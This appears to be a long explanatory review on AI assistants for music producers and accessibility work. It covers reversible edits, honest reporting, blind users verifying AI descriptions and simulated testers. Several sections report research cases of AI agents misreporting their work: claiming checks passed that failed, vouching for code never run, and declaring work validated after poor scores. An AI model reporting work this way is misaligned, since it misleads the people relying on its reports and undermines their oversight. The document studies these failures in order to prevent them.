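Producers also worry that AI will make music sound alike. One expert told Clemens and Marasović that a tool that only achieves the industry standard "might as well just be a preset". Participants in the text-to-music study raised the same concern, and one said the model did poorly with ethnic genres. Neither study measured similarity, but Clemens and Marasović cite research in which language models made people's ideas more alike across a group.

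A single producer can't easily notice an assistant making different people's songs sound alike. If it adds two decibels at 250 hertz whenever someone asks for warmth, each song may sound fine on its own. The sameness appears only across thousands of songs, most of which she will never hear. The novices who used Cococo rated their pieces as about equally unique with and without the extra controls, but each had heard only their own.

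How collaborators exchange ideas may also matter. In *Structuring Online Dyads* (Ahmed, Chandra and colleagues, 2019), pairs of people wrote slogans together online. Seeing a partner's idea with an explanation made people more creative, while chatting led their ideas to converge. Both partners were human, so this is only an analogy for working with an assistant, but it suggests that offering a brief idea with a reason might leave a producer more room than a long conversation about what to do.

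### When the assistant asks too much

An assistant that asks about everything leaves the person in charge but tires her. The pencil that asked for an opinion on every sketch annoyed some people within a single short task, and a mix can take hundreds of edits. In the website tests by Wu and colleagues, questions also used up turns the model could have spent building.

Producers differ in how much help they want, and the same producer may want more on some days than others. Clemens and Marasović heard from one amateur who wanted to state at the start of a session how much the assistant should do. Another wanted it to stay "out of my way" until something unusual happened. Several were glad to hand over housekeeping, such as grouping and color-coding tracks.

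A sensible default depends on how much trouble a mistake would cause. The assistant can name and color the tracks without asking, since a wrong color takes a second to fix. It can make a small tonal edit, tell her what it did, and wait. It should ask first if a change would take long to hear properly or would undo something she has already approved.

### Small edits that are easy to undo

The assistant can ask fewer questions if the producer can easily reverse what it does. In DAWZY, the open-source assistant by Elkins and colleagues, the language model writes a short script for each change, and the producer can undo all of the script's adjustments together. DAWZY also gives a reason for the change in plain language, so she knows what she would be undoing. Before each change, it reads the current state of the project, because the producer may have deleted a track since her last request, and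 an edit meant for track 3 would then land on the wrong instrument.

Twenty-one people rated DAWZY on five qualities. Enjoyment scored highest, at 4.48 out of 5, and control lowest, at 3.81. Even 3.81 is a good score, and there was no other assistant to compare it with. But control's low ranking suggests that an undo button doesn't by itself make people feel in control, perhaps because it helps only after the assistant has done something they didn't want.

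Small edits reduce how often that happens. In the REAPER tests by Wang and Li, models often went too far when a request described a sound. Between 29 and 32% of those edits moved the sound more than one and a half times as far as the reference edit did, compared with 0 to 4% when the request named the exact setting. Models also added edits that weren't in the reference. Of one model's 40 imperfect results on the descriptive requests, 24 contained every reference edit plus others.

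The extra edits may have sounded good, but they make a bad result harder to diagnose. If the assistant changes the equalizer, the compressor and the reverb together and the producer dislikes what she hears, the problem could be any one of the changes or any combination of them. That makes seven possible causes, compared with one if the assistant had made a single change.

Professionals work in small steps too. Wang and Li based their requests partly on a real session in which a client made 72 requests, many of them to correct earlier edits. In one, the client asked to raise the lead vocal in a single section "by only 0.1 dB". An assistant that isn't sure how much warmth the producer wants could start by adding one decibel at 250 hertz and let her ask for more.

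The steps help only if somebody listens between them. When Wang and Li gave one model a single attempt at exact requests, it removed 61% of the difference from the reference. When it could inspect and revise its work, it removed 85%. On requests that described a sound, revising made little difference (29% compared with 30%). The model could read the settings back to confirm that a control was at the right number, but it couldn't learn whether the microphone still sounded hollow, which a producer in a studio could tell it.

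Undo usually starts with the latest edit, so to remove a vocal boost from an hour ago she would also have to remove everything she has done since. The assistant should therefore save a named version each time she approves something, and record each edit in enough detail to reverse it separately. It should also keep the rejected versions. Four of Rezwana and Maher's participants wanted to go back to earlier sketches whose value they had recognized only after the program replaced them, and one proposed a "maybe" button for storing such sketches.

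The assistant can try a dozen equalizer settings without permission, but it should always ask before it sends the song to the label, because version history can't undo that.

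## Reporting work without claiming to have seen or heard it

After an hour of small edits, the producer can't replay them all, so she uses the message the assistant writes after each job to decide what to listen to again. If the assistant writes that the vocal sounds warm when it has only moved an equalizer band, she may skip the one passage she needed to hear. The assistant has overclaimed, meaning it has reported more than it perceived, measured or tested.

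The best evidence on overclaiming comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. They leave a log of the files they open and the commands they run, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

### What coding agents skip

For VISTA, Guo and colleagues had 14 coding agents build websites and Android apps from designs. They gave the agents a picture of each screen, a structure file with the position and size of its elements, and a written description. They told the agents to study all three before building a screen and to check the result against them afterwards.

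In 44.5% of runs, the log contains no sign that the agent opened a picture. In 73.0%, the agent skipped the final check. An agent can still produce a reasonable page this way because the structure file contains the layout, but it has no basis for reporting that the page looks like the design.

Agents sometimes don't open images even when they can. Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, accepts images, but in 71.1% of the Codex runs the agent never opened one. The figure was 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor, two similar products. The products ran different models, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the software around it caused the difference.

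The agents did follow some other instructions. When Guo and colleagues told two of the models which web framework to use, the models complied in 88.3% of runs. One possible reason for the difference is that the framework is visible in the finished code, while a reviewer would have to check the log to find out whether an agent looked at the picture.

Some agents also misreported their checks. The audit found incomplete verification in 27.2% of runs, and in 8.3% a check failed but the agent claimed it had passed. One agent building a job board ran a test script that stopped because a download program was missing. The agent still reported in its closing message that it had successfully checked the login and the pages. Both may have worked, but the agent hadn't finished testing them. Guo and colleagues found that 90.1% of the websites they audited had at least one control that did nothing when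 their software tried it, so a claim that everything worked would usually have been false.

The researchers' instructions may have made this worse. They told the agents that no user was available, that ending a run with a question would count as a failure, and that they shouldn't declare the work done until every check had passed. An agent that couldn't run a check therefore had no approved way to finish. OpenAI saw something similar when GPT-5.2 kept to a strict answer format instead of reporting that a chart was missing. A producer who wants honest reports should tell the assistant that "I couldn't check this" is an acceptable ending.

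### Claims that the record contradicts

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models build new AI agents from written requirements or improve existing ones. They then compared each final report with the log, the delivered files and the feedback the model had received.

| Final report | Number of reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the work is complete | 40 | 9 |
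| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

More than a fifth of the completion claims were false in some respect. The share of unsupported claims may be higher, because the researchers counted only claims that the record contradicted and left out those with no evidence either way.

A report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could turn out to be false, which partly explains the zero in the second row. An assistant's admission that something went wrong is probably true, so a producer with limited time should spend it checking her assistant's claims of success.

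In four of the six false reports about new agents, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another run, GPT-5.5 described improvements it had made to a file in its fourth version. The evaluation kept the third version, which had scored better, and there the file was still identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with.

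An assistant in a studio could easily do the same. It might measure the peaks, make one last change to the compressor, and export the song. If it then reported the earlier reading, the number would be correct for a version the producer doesn't have.

Other cases are harder to explain as mix-ups. Qwen3.6, a smaller model, reported that its research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, it had received scores of 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and feedback that no citations matched.

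Newer models seem to report their work more accurately. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested models on coding tasks it chose because they can lead models to misreport their work, for example by claiming checks they never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol left this unmentioned ten times as often as Astra.

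Progress has not been steady, though. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an AI grader to label replies from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. In about 259, it claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it hadn't. These are small shares of all replies, but many replies don't involve a tool or a finished piece of work. The researchers also had to leave out conversations with file attachments, so the figures don't cover people who upload a song or a screenshot.

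A producer can copy the missing-search test in a minute. She switches off the loudness meter, asks the assistant to check the song's loudness, and sees whether the assistant reports that the meter wasn't available.

### The accessiBe case

Companies overclaim too. The best-documented example in accessibility involves accessiBe, which sells an AI website plug-in called accessWidget. The company claimed that the plug-in could make any website comply with WCAG. It made this claim on its own website, on social media, and in articles on other sites that looked like impartial reviews.

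In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint against accessiBe and a proposed settlement. It alleged that accessWidget had not made all its customers' websites compliant, so the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and that accessiBe had passed off articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. "Overstating a product's AI or other capabilities without adequate evidence is deceptive," said Samuel Levine, who headed the agency's consumer protection bureau.

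The FTC approved the final order in April 2025 by a vote of 3 to 0. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep a website compliant over time. It also bars the company from misrepresenting material facts about its products and from passing off reviews or endorsers as independent. When the FTC announced the settlement, the penalty for breaking such an order was up to $51,744 per violation.

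accessiBe had defended its product in public long before the complaint. The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli, in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, recounts that the company's chief executive at the time answered his criticisms in August 2020 with a video response and demonstration. It runs for more than two hours, and the FTC later included it among the exhibits in the case. The company then agreed to settle, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

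Roselli considers the $1 million payment far too small. He cites reports that accessiBe's 2024 revenue was $51.3 million, so the payment equals about one week's revenue, and he expects that similar companies may see such payments as a cost of doing business. The limit on future claims could matter more than the money, but only if the FTC enforces it.

The case was about whether the company's claims were honest, not about what accessibility law requires of websites. Two of the commissioners called accessiBe's conduct deceptive in a joint statement. According to Roselli, they added that their support didn't mean they thought website operators must ensure the outside sites they connect to are accessible.

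### Evidence about other people's experience

The order allows accessiBe to make its claim if it can support it. Supporting "any website" would require tests on a wide range of sites, including badly built ones. Success on a few sites would be weak evidence that the product works on others. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 11 of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on their practice cases at the end of development, but they averaged 9.9 on new cases. One of them contained database queries written specifically for its two practice cases.

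The claim "complies with WCAG" would need support from human testers as well as software, because automated checkers find only some faults. "Stays compliant" would need repeated checks, since a shop owner may later add a picture without a text label.

Even full compliance wouldn't show that a blind customer can buy a train ticket without help. Somebody has to ask blind customers to try it.

An assistant that reports "The checkout now works for blind users" therefore makes the same kind of claim as accessiBe, possibly on less evidence. It could instead report that all 14 buttons have text labels and that an automated checker found no errors on the page. If three blind customers have tried the checkout and two bought a ticket without help, it can report that result.

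An assistant's report should also say who did the testing. Assistants can now ask a language model to play a user, and "Users found the page easier" would be misleading if no person had opened the page. Readers would take it for independent evidence, as people allegedly did with accessiBe's articles.

### A report in four parts

An assistant can avoid most overclaiming by reporting what it changed, what it measured, what it inspected and how, and what only the person can judge.

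Suppose the assistant was about to write, "The vocal now sounds warm and clear." With the four questions, the report might become:

| Part | Report |
|---|---|
| Changed | Raised the lead vocal by 2 decibels around 250 hertz in the chorus, then turned it down by 0.4 decibels to keep its loudness the same. |
| Measured | The exported vocal is 1.6 decibels stronger around 250 hertz. The song's highest peak is −1.3 decibels, within your limit of −1. |
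| Inspected | Read the settings back from the equalizer. Did not listen to the result. |
| For you to judge | Is the voice warmer? Are the words still clear when the guitars come in at 1:04? |

The assistant now asks whether the vocal is warm and clear instead of claiming that it is, and the producer knows where in the song to listen. She also knows that the assistant hasn't heard the vocal, which the original sentence hid.

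The assistant may be able to add evidence about clarity by running speech recognition on the chorus before and after the edit. It could then report, under measurements, that the program recognized 41 of the 46 words before the edit and 40 after. This is evidence against a serious loss of clarity, but a listener may still find it hard to follow words that a program can recognize.

An assistant that accepts audio can write more under "Inspected" if it gives the producer enough information to weigh its opinion. It could write, for example, "I compared the old and new choruses by ear, in both orders, and found the new one warmer each time. My judgments of this kind have matched 15 of your last 20 choices." It should leave its opinion out if its judgments match the producer's choices about as often as guesses would, or if it has never passed a test with a missing or swapped recording.

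If the producer is comparing versions blind, the assistant should hold back the report until she has chosen, because the first line would reveal which version is which.

"The page looks great on mobile" is an even weaker sentence, since it leaves open which page, which phone and who looked. A supportable version might be:

| Part | Report |
|---|---|
| Changed | On screens narrower than 600 pixels, the three price boxes now form a single column. |
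| Measured | At widths of 360, 393 and 430 pixels, nothing runs off the side of the home page or the price page. The lowest contrast ratio for text is 4.6. |
| Inspected | Opened screenshots of both pages at 393 pixels, taken in a desktop browser. Did not check the other four pages, a real phone or a screen reader. |
| For you to judge | Does the price page look balanced on your phone? Do you notice the monthly price first? |

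One screenshot isn't enough because phone screens vary in width. The Android designs in VISTA range from 360 to 430 units wide. The third line also distinguishes opening a screenshot from reading the code that should produce it. Guo and colleagues had to tell the agents that built phone apps that listing an image file or reading its bytes wasn't the same as looking at the picture.

Some questions in the last row need to be answered by someone other than the designer. If blind customers will buy tickets on the page, the assistant should write that an experienced screen-reader user needs to try buying one, and let the designer decide whether to arrange that.

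The format also needs a way to report failed checks. If the meter didn't load, the second line should read "Peak level: not measured, because the meter didn't load." Having to fill in that line makes it harder for an agent to ignore a failed check, as the agent that built the job board did. For a very small edit, all four parts fit in a few words: "Vocal up 1 decibel at 250 hertz. Level checked, not heard. Warm enough?"

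### Filling in the report from the log

A model can fill in this form falsely, just as it can write a false summary. The software that runs the assistant should therefore complete as much of the first three parts as possible from its own log. The log already contains the changed settings, each meter's readings, and the names of the image and audio files the assistant opened. The model then only has to write the questions for the person and explain anything unusual.

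The software can also guard against measurements taken from the wrong version of a file. It can store each measurement with the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the fingerprint of the delivered file is different, the software marks the measurement as out of date and measures again. This would catch the mistake GPT-5.6 Sol made when it vouched for a program it had changed since checking it.

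A log can show that the assistant opened the song, but not that its comments depended on what was in it or that it chose sensible checks. For example, a report with ten measurements of the bass could look impressive even if nobody can understand the vocal.

### Caveats and questions that people stop reading

An assistant's reports become nearly useless if it avoids overclaiming by attaching a warning to every one. Suppose it makes 50 edits, and five have a fault the producer would want to fix. If every report ends with "Please check this carefully, as the result may not be what you want", she can't use the warning to choose which edits to check, because each still has a 10% chance of a fault. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take her 25 minutes, so after a while she will probably stop reading the warnings.

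Now suppose the assistant flags only eight edits, and four of them are faulty. A flagged edit has a 50% chance of being faulty, and an unflagged one has about a 2% chance (one in 42). She can check the eight in four minutes. She will miss one fault, but she would miss more if she had learned to skip the warnings. She also has good reason to rely more on the unflagged edits, which she would not have if every edit carried a warning.

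A useful caveat names something specific that could be wrong and how to find out, such as "The boost may hide the words at 1:04, where the guitars are loudest." "AI can make mistakes" isn't useful because it is equally true of every edit. A simple rule is to delete any caveat that would fit the previous report just as well.

An assistant's inability to hear is awkward to report because it applies to every edit and still matters. The assistant can explain it once at the start of the session, then include the words "not heard" in each report. They take almost no time to read, and a producer who returns to the project a month later will still find them there.

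Needless questions waste time in the same way. Williams and colleagues track "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. They found it in about 18 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, down from 45 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI lists these requests among deceptive behaviors. A model that makes one can appear diligent without having done any of the work.

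On these figures, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished about 15 times as often as it asked a needless question of this kind, so overclaiming looks like the bigger problem, at least in ordinary chats. The comparison is rough, because an AI grader applied both labels and the second covers only questions that replaced the work. It excludes pointless caveats and questions added after the job was done.

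A model can also ask too few questions, as GPT-5.4 did in health conversations where information might be missing. When the conversation already contained enough information, asking fewer questions made its answers more precise.

The benefit of requiring confirmation depends on how careful the model already is. OpenAI tested models on office tasks that it had designed to cause mistakes, such as sending private data to the wrong person or making a purchase nobody had approved. It ran the tests with and without a policy that listed when the model must stop and ask. The table shows how often something went wrong.

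| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than half the bad outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. It made little difference overall for Astra, though unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. A studio that wrote strict rules for an older assistant should review them when it changes models, because some of the assistant's questions may no longer be worth the interruption. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has let developers write their own confirmation policies, so the maker of a music program can decide which actions need approval.

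The assistant also has to word its questions carefully. A modest-sounding question like "Would you like the vocal even warmer?" assumes that the vocal is already warm, which the assistant doesn't know. Asking "Is it warmer?" lets the producer judge that.

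## When the person overseeing cannot perceive the result either

The producer can settle most doubts about a vocal by playing it. A blind podcaster who asks an assistant for cover art can't see the result, so if the assistant reports that the title is easy to read, he has to rely on that report. The sighted developer whose assistant builds a ticket page can see the page, but she can't experience it as her blind customers will.

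### How blind people check AI descriptions

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States, 25 totally blind and one with low vision. All regularly used phone apps that describe what the camera captures. Before the interview, each person sent examples of descriptions they trusted, doubted or weren't sure about.

Most of these users had learned what the apps get wrong by trying them where a mistake would do no harm. One pointed Be My AI, an app based on GPT-4, at the shelves of a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Another had heard "dot corn" for "dot com" so often that they now corrected it automatically.

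Participants also used their other senses. When an app said a frozen package might be an ice pop, the package's owner felt three corncobs under the cellophane. Participants asked sighted friends or relatives about important questions and whoever was nearby about minor ones, such as a driver who could confirm the color of a shirt.

Checking one app against another often failed. One app identified an object in a room as a clock and another identified it as a hat, so the user knew something was wrong but not what the object was. Another user knew that Be My AI had listed a grill's buttons in the wrong order, but couldn't check them with Seeing AI, an older app, because it reads text and the buttons had symbols. A school employee used a better check that didn't need a camera. After asking Be My AI for the extension number on an office phone, the employee called that number and reached the school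 counselor.

Questioning the app's answers didn't reliably help either. Be My AI apologized for the wrong extension, but it kept describing another user's white cane as a hiking pole after the user asked whether it was a cane. An apology is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, since a model may also abandon a correct answer when challenged.

Participants disagreed about whether apps should report confidence levels. An app had identified one participant's cat as a rattlesnake, and that participant would have liked to hear "10% rattlesnake". Another objected that the app has nothing to measure its accuracy against. Many couldn't tell whether a mistake came from the model or from a badly aimed photo.

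These interviews took place in 2023, and descriptions have improved since. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that multimodal models make fewer errors of every type than earlier models did. In *ADCanvas* (2026), blind and low-vision people used an AI tool to write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. Only four of the tool's 68 answers to visual questions contained anything false. But at that rate, if errors are independent, someone who asks 20 questions about a video has about a 70% chance of getting at least one false answer.

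In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an AI agent to operate desktop programs over three weeks. The best of five models, GPT-5, succeeded on 52.5% of 1,258 commands. Newer models may well do better, but a user who can't see the screen still needs a way to find out which commands failed.

### Comparing several descriptions

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a prototype designed to make comparing answers easier. It sends a picture and a question to three models, three times each. Another model merges the nine answers but keeps the disagreements, such as "a marble or glass or wood top" for a coffee table, with a count of the answers that support each option. A short summary lists what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on, and what only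 one mentioned.

Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive some light, used it with nine pictures. The researchers chose difficult ones, including a crowded map, a poor photo of a medicine bottle and an outfit that might or might not match. For each picture, participants got a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the merged version with its summary. They had up to four minutes to point out anything that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion.

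| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged version as with one description. That overstates how much better they became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors the descriptions contained. The drop in perceived reliability was probably appropriate for these pictures, but the study included no easy pictures, so we can't tell whether the same display would make people distrust a good description.

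With only one description, participants had to judge by its style. One woman trusted the description of a bar graph because it "sounded more factual", although that graph was among the pictures with the most factual errors in their descriptions. When participants had several descriptions, inconsistencies between them prompted about 95% of the flags. These inconsistencies sometimes misled people too, as when one participant doubted a correct figure for Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

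The researchers didn't report how long each format took, but a screen reader reads in order, so nine descriptions take about nine times as long to hear as one. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much to process, and 11 liked the short summary best. Even the summary takes longer to hear than a single sentence, so it makes more sense for a medicine label than for every holiday photo.

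### Why agreement is weak evidence

People who catch errors by noticing when models disagree will miss any error that all the models make. Suppose three models each misread the dose on 10 of every 100 medicine labels. If their errors were independent, all three would be right on about 73 labels in 100, and all three would be wrong on about one in 1,000. Even if those wrong readings always matched, a dose all three agreed on would be correct more than 99.8% of the time.

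Now suppose eight of the 100 labels have glare that turns a 6 into an 8 for every model, and each model also misreads two labels that the others read correctly. Each is still wrong on ten. The three disagree on six labels and agree on the other 94, of which 86 are right:

chance that an agreed reading is right = 86 ÷ 94 ≈ 91.5%

A single model was already right 90% of the time, so agreement between the models adds almost nothing. Disagreement is still useful, because one model is wrong on each of those six labels and the person knows to check them.

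*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. That work used text, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes picture examples in which three independently trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the image. Nine descriptions from three models are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent descriptions.

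A person can do better by getting descriptions that don't all depend on the same photo. A second photo from another angle may remove the glare. A pharmacist who looks up the prescription doesn't depend on the photo at all.

### Making images and objects without seeing them

Checking gets harder when a blind person is making something, because he has to judge whether a description is true and also decide what to change. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two tools for this. GenAssist helps people who generate images from text to check the details they asked for, learn about details they didn't ask for, and compare candidate images. EditScribe describes an image in several ways after each edit, so the person can check the change and ask for another edit.

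Both tools would help the podcaster. With GenAssist, he might learn that one cover has a microphone he never requested, and with EditScribe, he might confirm that it is gone after he asks for its removal. But Chen and colleagues point out that such tools' descriptions can contain errors.

Kim and colleagues tested whether language would be enough if the descriptions had no such errors. Gene Kim, a blind engineer, first had 12 sighted people describe 3D models to him while he shaped what he understood in clay. The team wrote scripts based on how these people described the models, then checked the scripts for accuracy. Ten blind or low-vision people then asked questions about models such as a dragon, a skull and the US Supreme Court building. A sighted researcher played the AI and answered only from the script. Participants made a clay copy, rated their confidence, and asked for one change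 to the model.

Everyone found the opening description overwhelming, yet most wanted more detail. One participant estimated it might take three pages of text to convey what a sighted person gets in 15 seconds. Many discovered what they were missing only when they had to request a change. A man who wanted to add claws to the dragon realized he didn't know whether it already had any. Another wanted to change the writing on the Supreme Court building, but nobody had told him whether there was any.

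Kim and colleagues call this the use-to-editing gap. A person can understand an object well enough to recognize or use it but not to change it, because an edit may affect parts he never thought to ask about. They identify four ways a description can fail, and inaccuracy is only one. The examples below apply these four failures to the podcaster's cover.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description gives the wrong color for the title. |
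| Completeness | It doesn't mention that the title covers part of his face. |
| Expression | It correctly places the logo on "his right", and he can't tell whether that means his own right or the viewer's. |
| Navigation | The assistant would mention the overlap if he asked, but he doesn't know to ask. |

A sighted reviewer could easily approve a description with either of the last two failures, because the information in it is correct. The blind person may not notice them either. Two of the ten participants gave themselves the top confidence rating of 7 for both their models, but a researcher gave all their clay copies the lowest score. Clay copies are a rough test, because they also depend on skill with clay, and only one person scored them. Still, the podcaster's feeling that he understands the cover isn't good evidence that he does.

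An assistant can reduce these failures by asking what he wants to change before it describes anything. If he wants a longer title, it should first describe the title, the space around it, and whatever the extra words would cover.

### What touch adds

Touching a printed dragon would have settled the question about claws in a second. Touch also reveals features that nobody thought to mention, which a conversation misses. Kim and colleagues didn't test printed models, though, and they warn that relying on prints limits how far blind people can lead their own design work. They also note that touch displays have low resolution, and that existing touch and sound devices miss hollows, small parts and precise outlines. A sensible compromise is to work from descriptions and print the model when a mistake would be serious.

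Touch can also expose a bad description. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said that if two models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, he could hold it to find out and would then distrust the model that got it wrong. That is reasonable, but a model that gets the shape right may still misread the dose.

A print with raised lines could let the podcaster feel how large the title is and whether it overlaps his portrait. It wouldn't convey the colors or whether the cover looks inviting. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants enjoyed hearing several models' opinions on such matters, but the podcaster still needs opinions from people too.

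### Coding assistants and what developers overlook

Coding assistants don't reliably make up for what a sighted developer overlooks.

*CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 16 developers without accessibility training changed the code of two real websites, using GitHub Copilot for half the tasks and no AI assistant for the rest. Tasks such as adding a contact form required accessible code to be done properly, but the instructions didn't mention accessibility. None of the developers asked Copilot for accessible code, including the two who knew the WCAG guidelines. Their code was about as accessible with Copilot as without it.

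Copilot sometimes left a picture's description blank with a note to fill it in, and developers pasted the code unchanged. Automated checkers didn't flag these blanks, because a blank description is also the correct way to mark a picture as decorative. The developer, the assistant and the checker could therefore all pass a page where a blind reader would never know the picture was there.

The researchers then built CodeA11y, an extension that writes accessible code by default, points out errors that a checker has found, and reminds developers to finish what it can't do. They tested it against plain Copilot with 20 other developers and scored each task from 0 to 2. The average for form labels rose from 0.5 to 1.5, and for picture descriptions from 0.1 to 0.7. Nobody left a description blank this time, but half still wrote uninformative ones. When reminders appeared in a window that developers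 had to close, the developers read the first few and then closed the rest without reading them.

Newer agents that build whole websites have the same blind spot. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026), coding agents running models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 built 90 websites from requests that didn't mention accessibility. Eighty of the sites passed every test of their features, but all 90 had accessibility violations, and three automated checkers found an average of 80 faulty elements per site. Almost half the agents whose reasoning the researchers could read mentioned accessibility at some point, but no agent in the study ran an accessibility check.

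The researchers combined the checkers' findings into a score:

accessibility score = 100 × (1 − (share of elements with a violation + share of criteria violated) ÷ 2)

The average score was 88, but a high score doesn't mean that a blind person can use the page. If the only fault on a ticket page with 200 elements is a "Pay" button that a screen reader can't announce, a blind customer may be unable to buy a ticket. The page still scores almost 98 if the checkers cover 25 criteria and the button violates one.

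Huq and colleagues had agents rebuild 24 of the sites with a Skill (a file of instructions that an agent can load) that told them to audit accessibility. The average score rose from 88.1 to 92.1, but only 11 of the 24 agents ran an accessibility check. The sites also worked less well, passing 78% of the feature tests instead of 97%. A narrower Skill with scripts for checking contrast raised the score about as much and lowered the pass rate only to 94%. A developer who asks for an accessible page should therefore retest all its features.

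Some repairs for one group of users created problems for another. Agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden names for screen readers, but the names no longer matched the visible words. People who control a computer by voice say the words they see on a button, and the software may then fail to find it.

Disabled developers would be more likely to notice such faults, but the tools can also be inaccessible to them. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) describes on-screen coding suggestions that NVDA, a widely used screen reader, couldn't reach.

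### What disabled testers find

Huq and colleagues also had three blind people try some of the sites. The table shows how many problems each reported on three sites built without a Skill, next to the number of elements the checkers had flagged.

| Website | Problems reported by each tester | Elements flagged by software |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalog | 4, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Meal planner | 10, 7, 5 | 15 |
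| Travel journal | 2, 2, 3 | 25 |

The travel journal was the worst site according to the checkers, but the testers had far more trouble with the meal planner, which is full of forms. A developer who relied on the checkers could easily have worked on the wrong site. One likely reason for the mismatch is that many of the flagged elements had poor contrast, which matters to people with low vision but not to people who are totally blind.

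On the meal planner, one tester reported twice as many problems as another, so a single tester is much better than none but is likely to miss some. When the same people tried versions built with the general Skill, the total they reported fell only from 38 problems to 32, and one tester found one more problem on the meal planner than before.

Disabled users also notice when a feature works as intended but is still a nuisance. Seeing AI helps people photograph a document by announcing which of its edges are in view. Participants told Alharbi and colleagues that they then had to work out which way to move the phone, and by how much. One suggested that the app instead tell people where to point the camera. A developer who can see the page on the screen never has to work this out, so the announcements would seem fine to her.

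Captions and magnification hide problems in much the same way. A developer who can hear a video will mentally fill in whatever the captions leave out, such as a knock that makes everyone turn around. Someone who magnifies the ticket page sees only part of it at a time, so if she presses "Pay" in one corner and the error message appears in another, she may think nothing happened.

*ScreenAudit* (2025) cites research showing that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) cover only some of the problems users meet. Among studies of AI and accessibility, the review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) found 21 on missing or vague picture descriptions but only a handful on problems that affect people with cognitive and learning disabilities, such as overloaded pages or a missing undo. Three blind testers can't represent the experience of these users either.

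### Simulated disabled users

Finding disabled testers takes time and money, so developers sometimes use stand-ins. *Insight* (2026) describes a phone tool for blind people that its developers tested on 11 students who were not blind and had to look away from the phone. A student who looks away for an hour, like a sighted developer trying out a screen reader, lacks the habits that Alharbi and colleagues' participants had built up over years. Even *VIP-Sim* (2025), which presents a simulator of vision impairments, cites advice that unrepresentative users suit only preliminary tests.

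Language models can now play the user instead. They are cheap and always available, which matters when the intended users are hard to recruit. *UXAgent* (2025), which describes a system that generates simulated participants for website tests, nonetheless argues that these shouldn't replace people. It suggests using them in a trial run to improve a study before any people take part.

Simulated users don't reliably behave like real ones. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) cites studies that found their ratings and responses didn't match those of real users. A model can guess how a page would behave with a screen reader, but checking that guess requires running one. ScreenAudit operates a real screen reader and gives the model its output, though this still doesn't show how a person would cope. Simulations can also reinforce stereotypes,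 and *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites evidence that exercises in imitating a disability can lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do.

Another objection to simulated testers would apply even if their predictions were good. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) appeals to the principle of "nothing about us without us", which holds that disabled people should take part in decisions that affect them. A disabled person who takes part can insist that the developer has asked the wrong question, which a simulated tester can't do.

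*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that theory can settle only so much and that researchers should test how well simulations predict people. That is a fair point about accuracy. But for this use the test requires disabled participants, and it doesn't answer the objection about who gets a say.

A simulated user is more useful when it fails than when it succeeds. If it can't find the "Pay" button through a real screen reader, the developer can inspect the button and confirm the fault. If it buys a ticket, she knows only that a program can buy one, and a program may get through a long, badly ordered page that would wear a person out. She can use the simulated user to find and fix obvious faults first, so that the people she pays to test the page don't spend their session reporting missing labels.

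### What to try, and in what order

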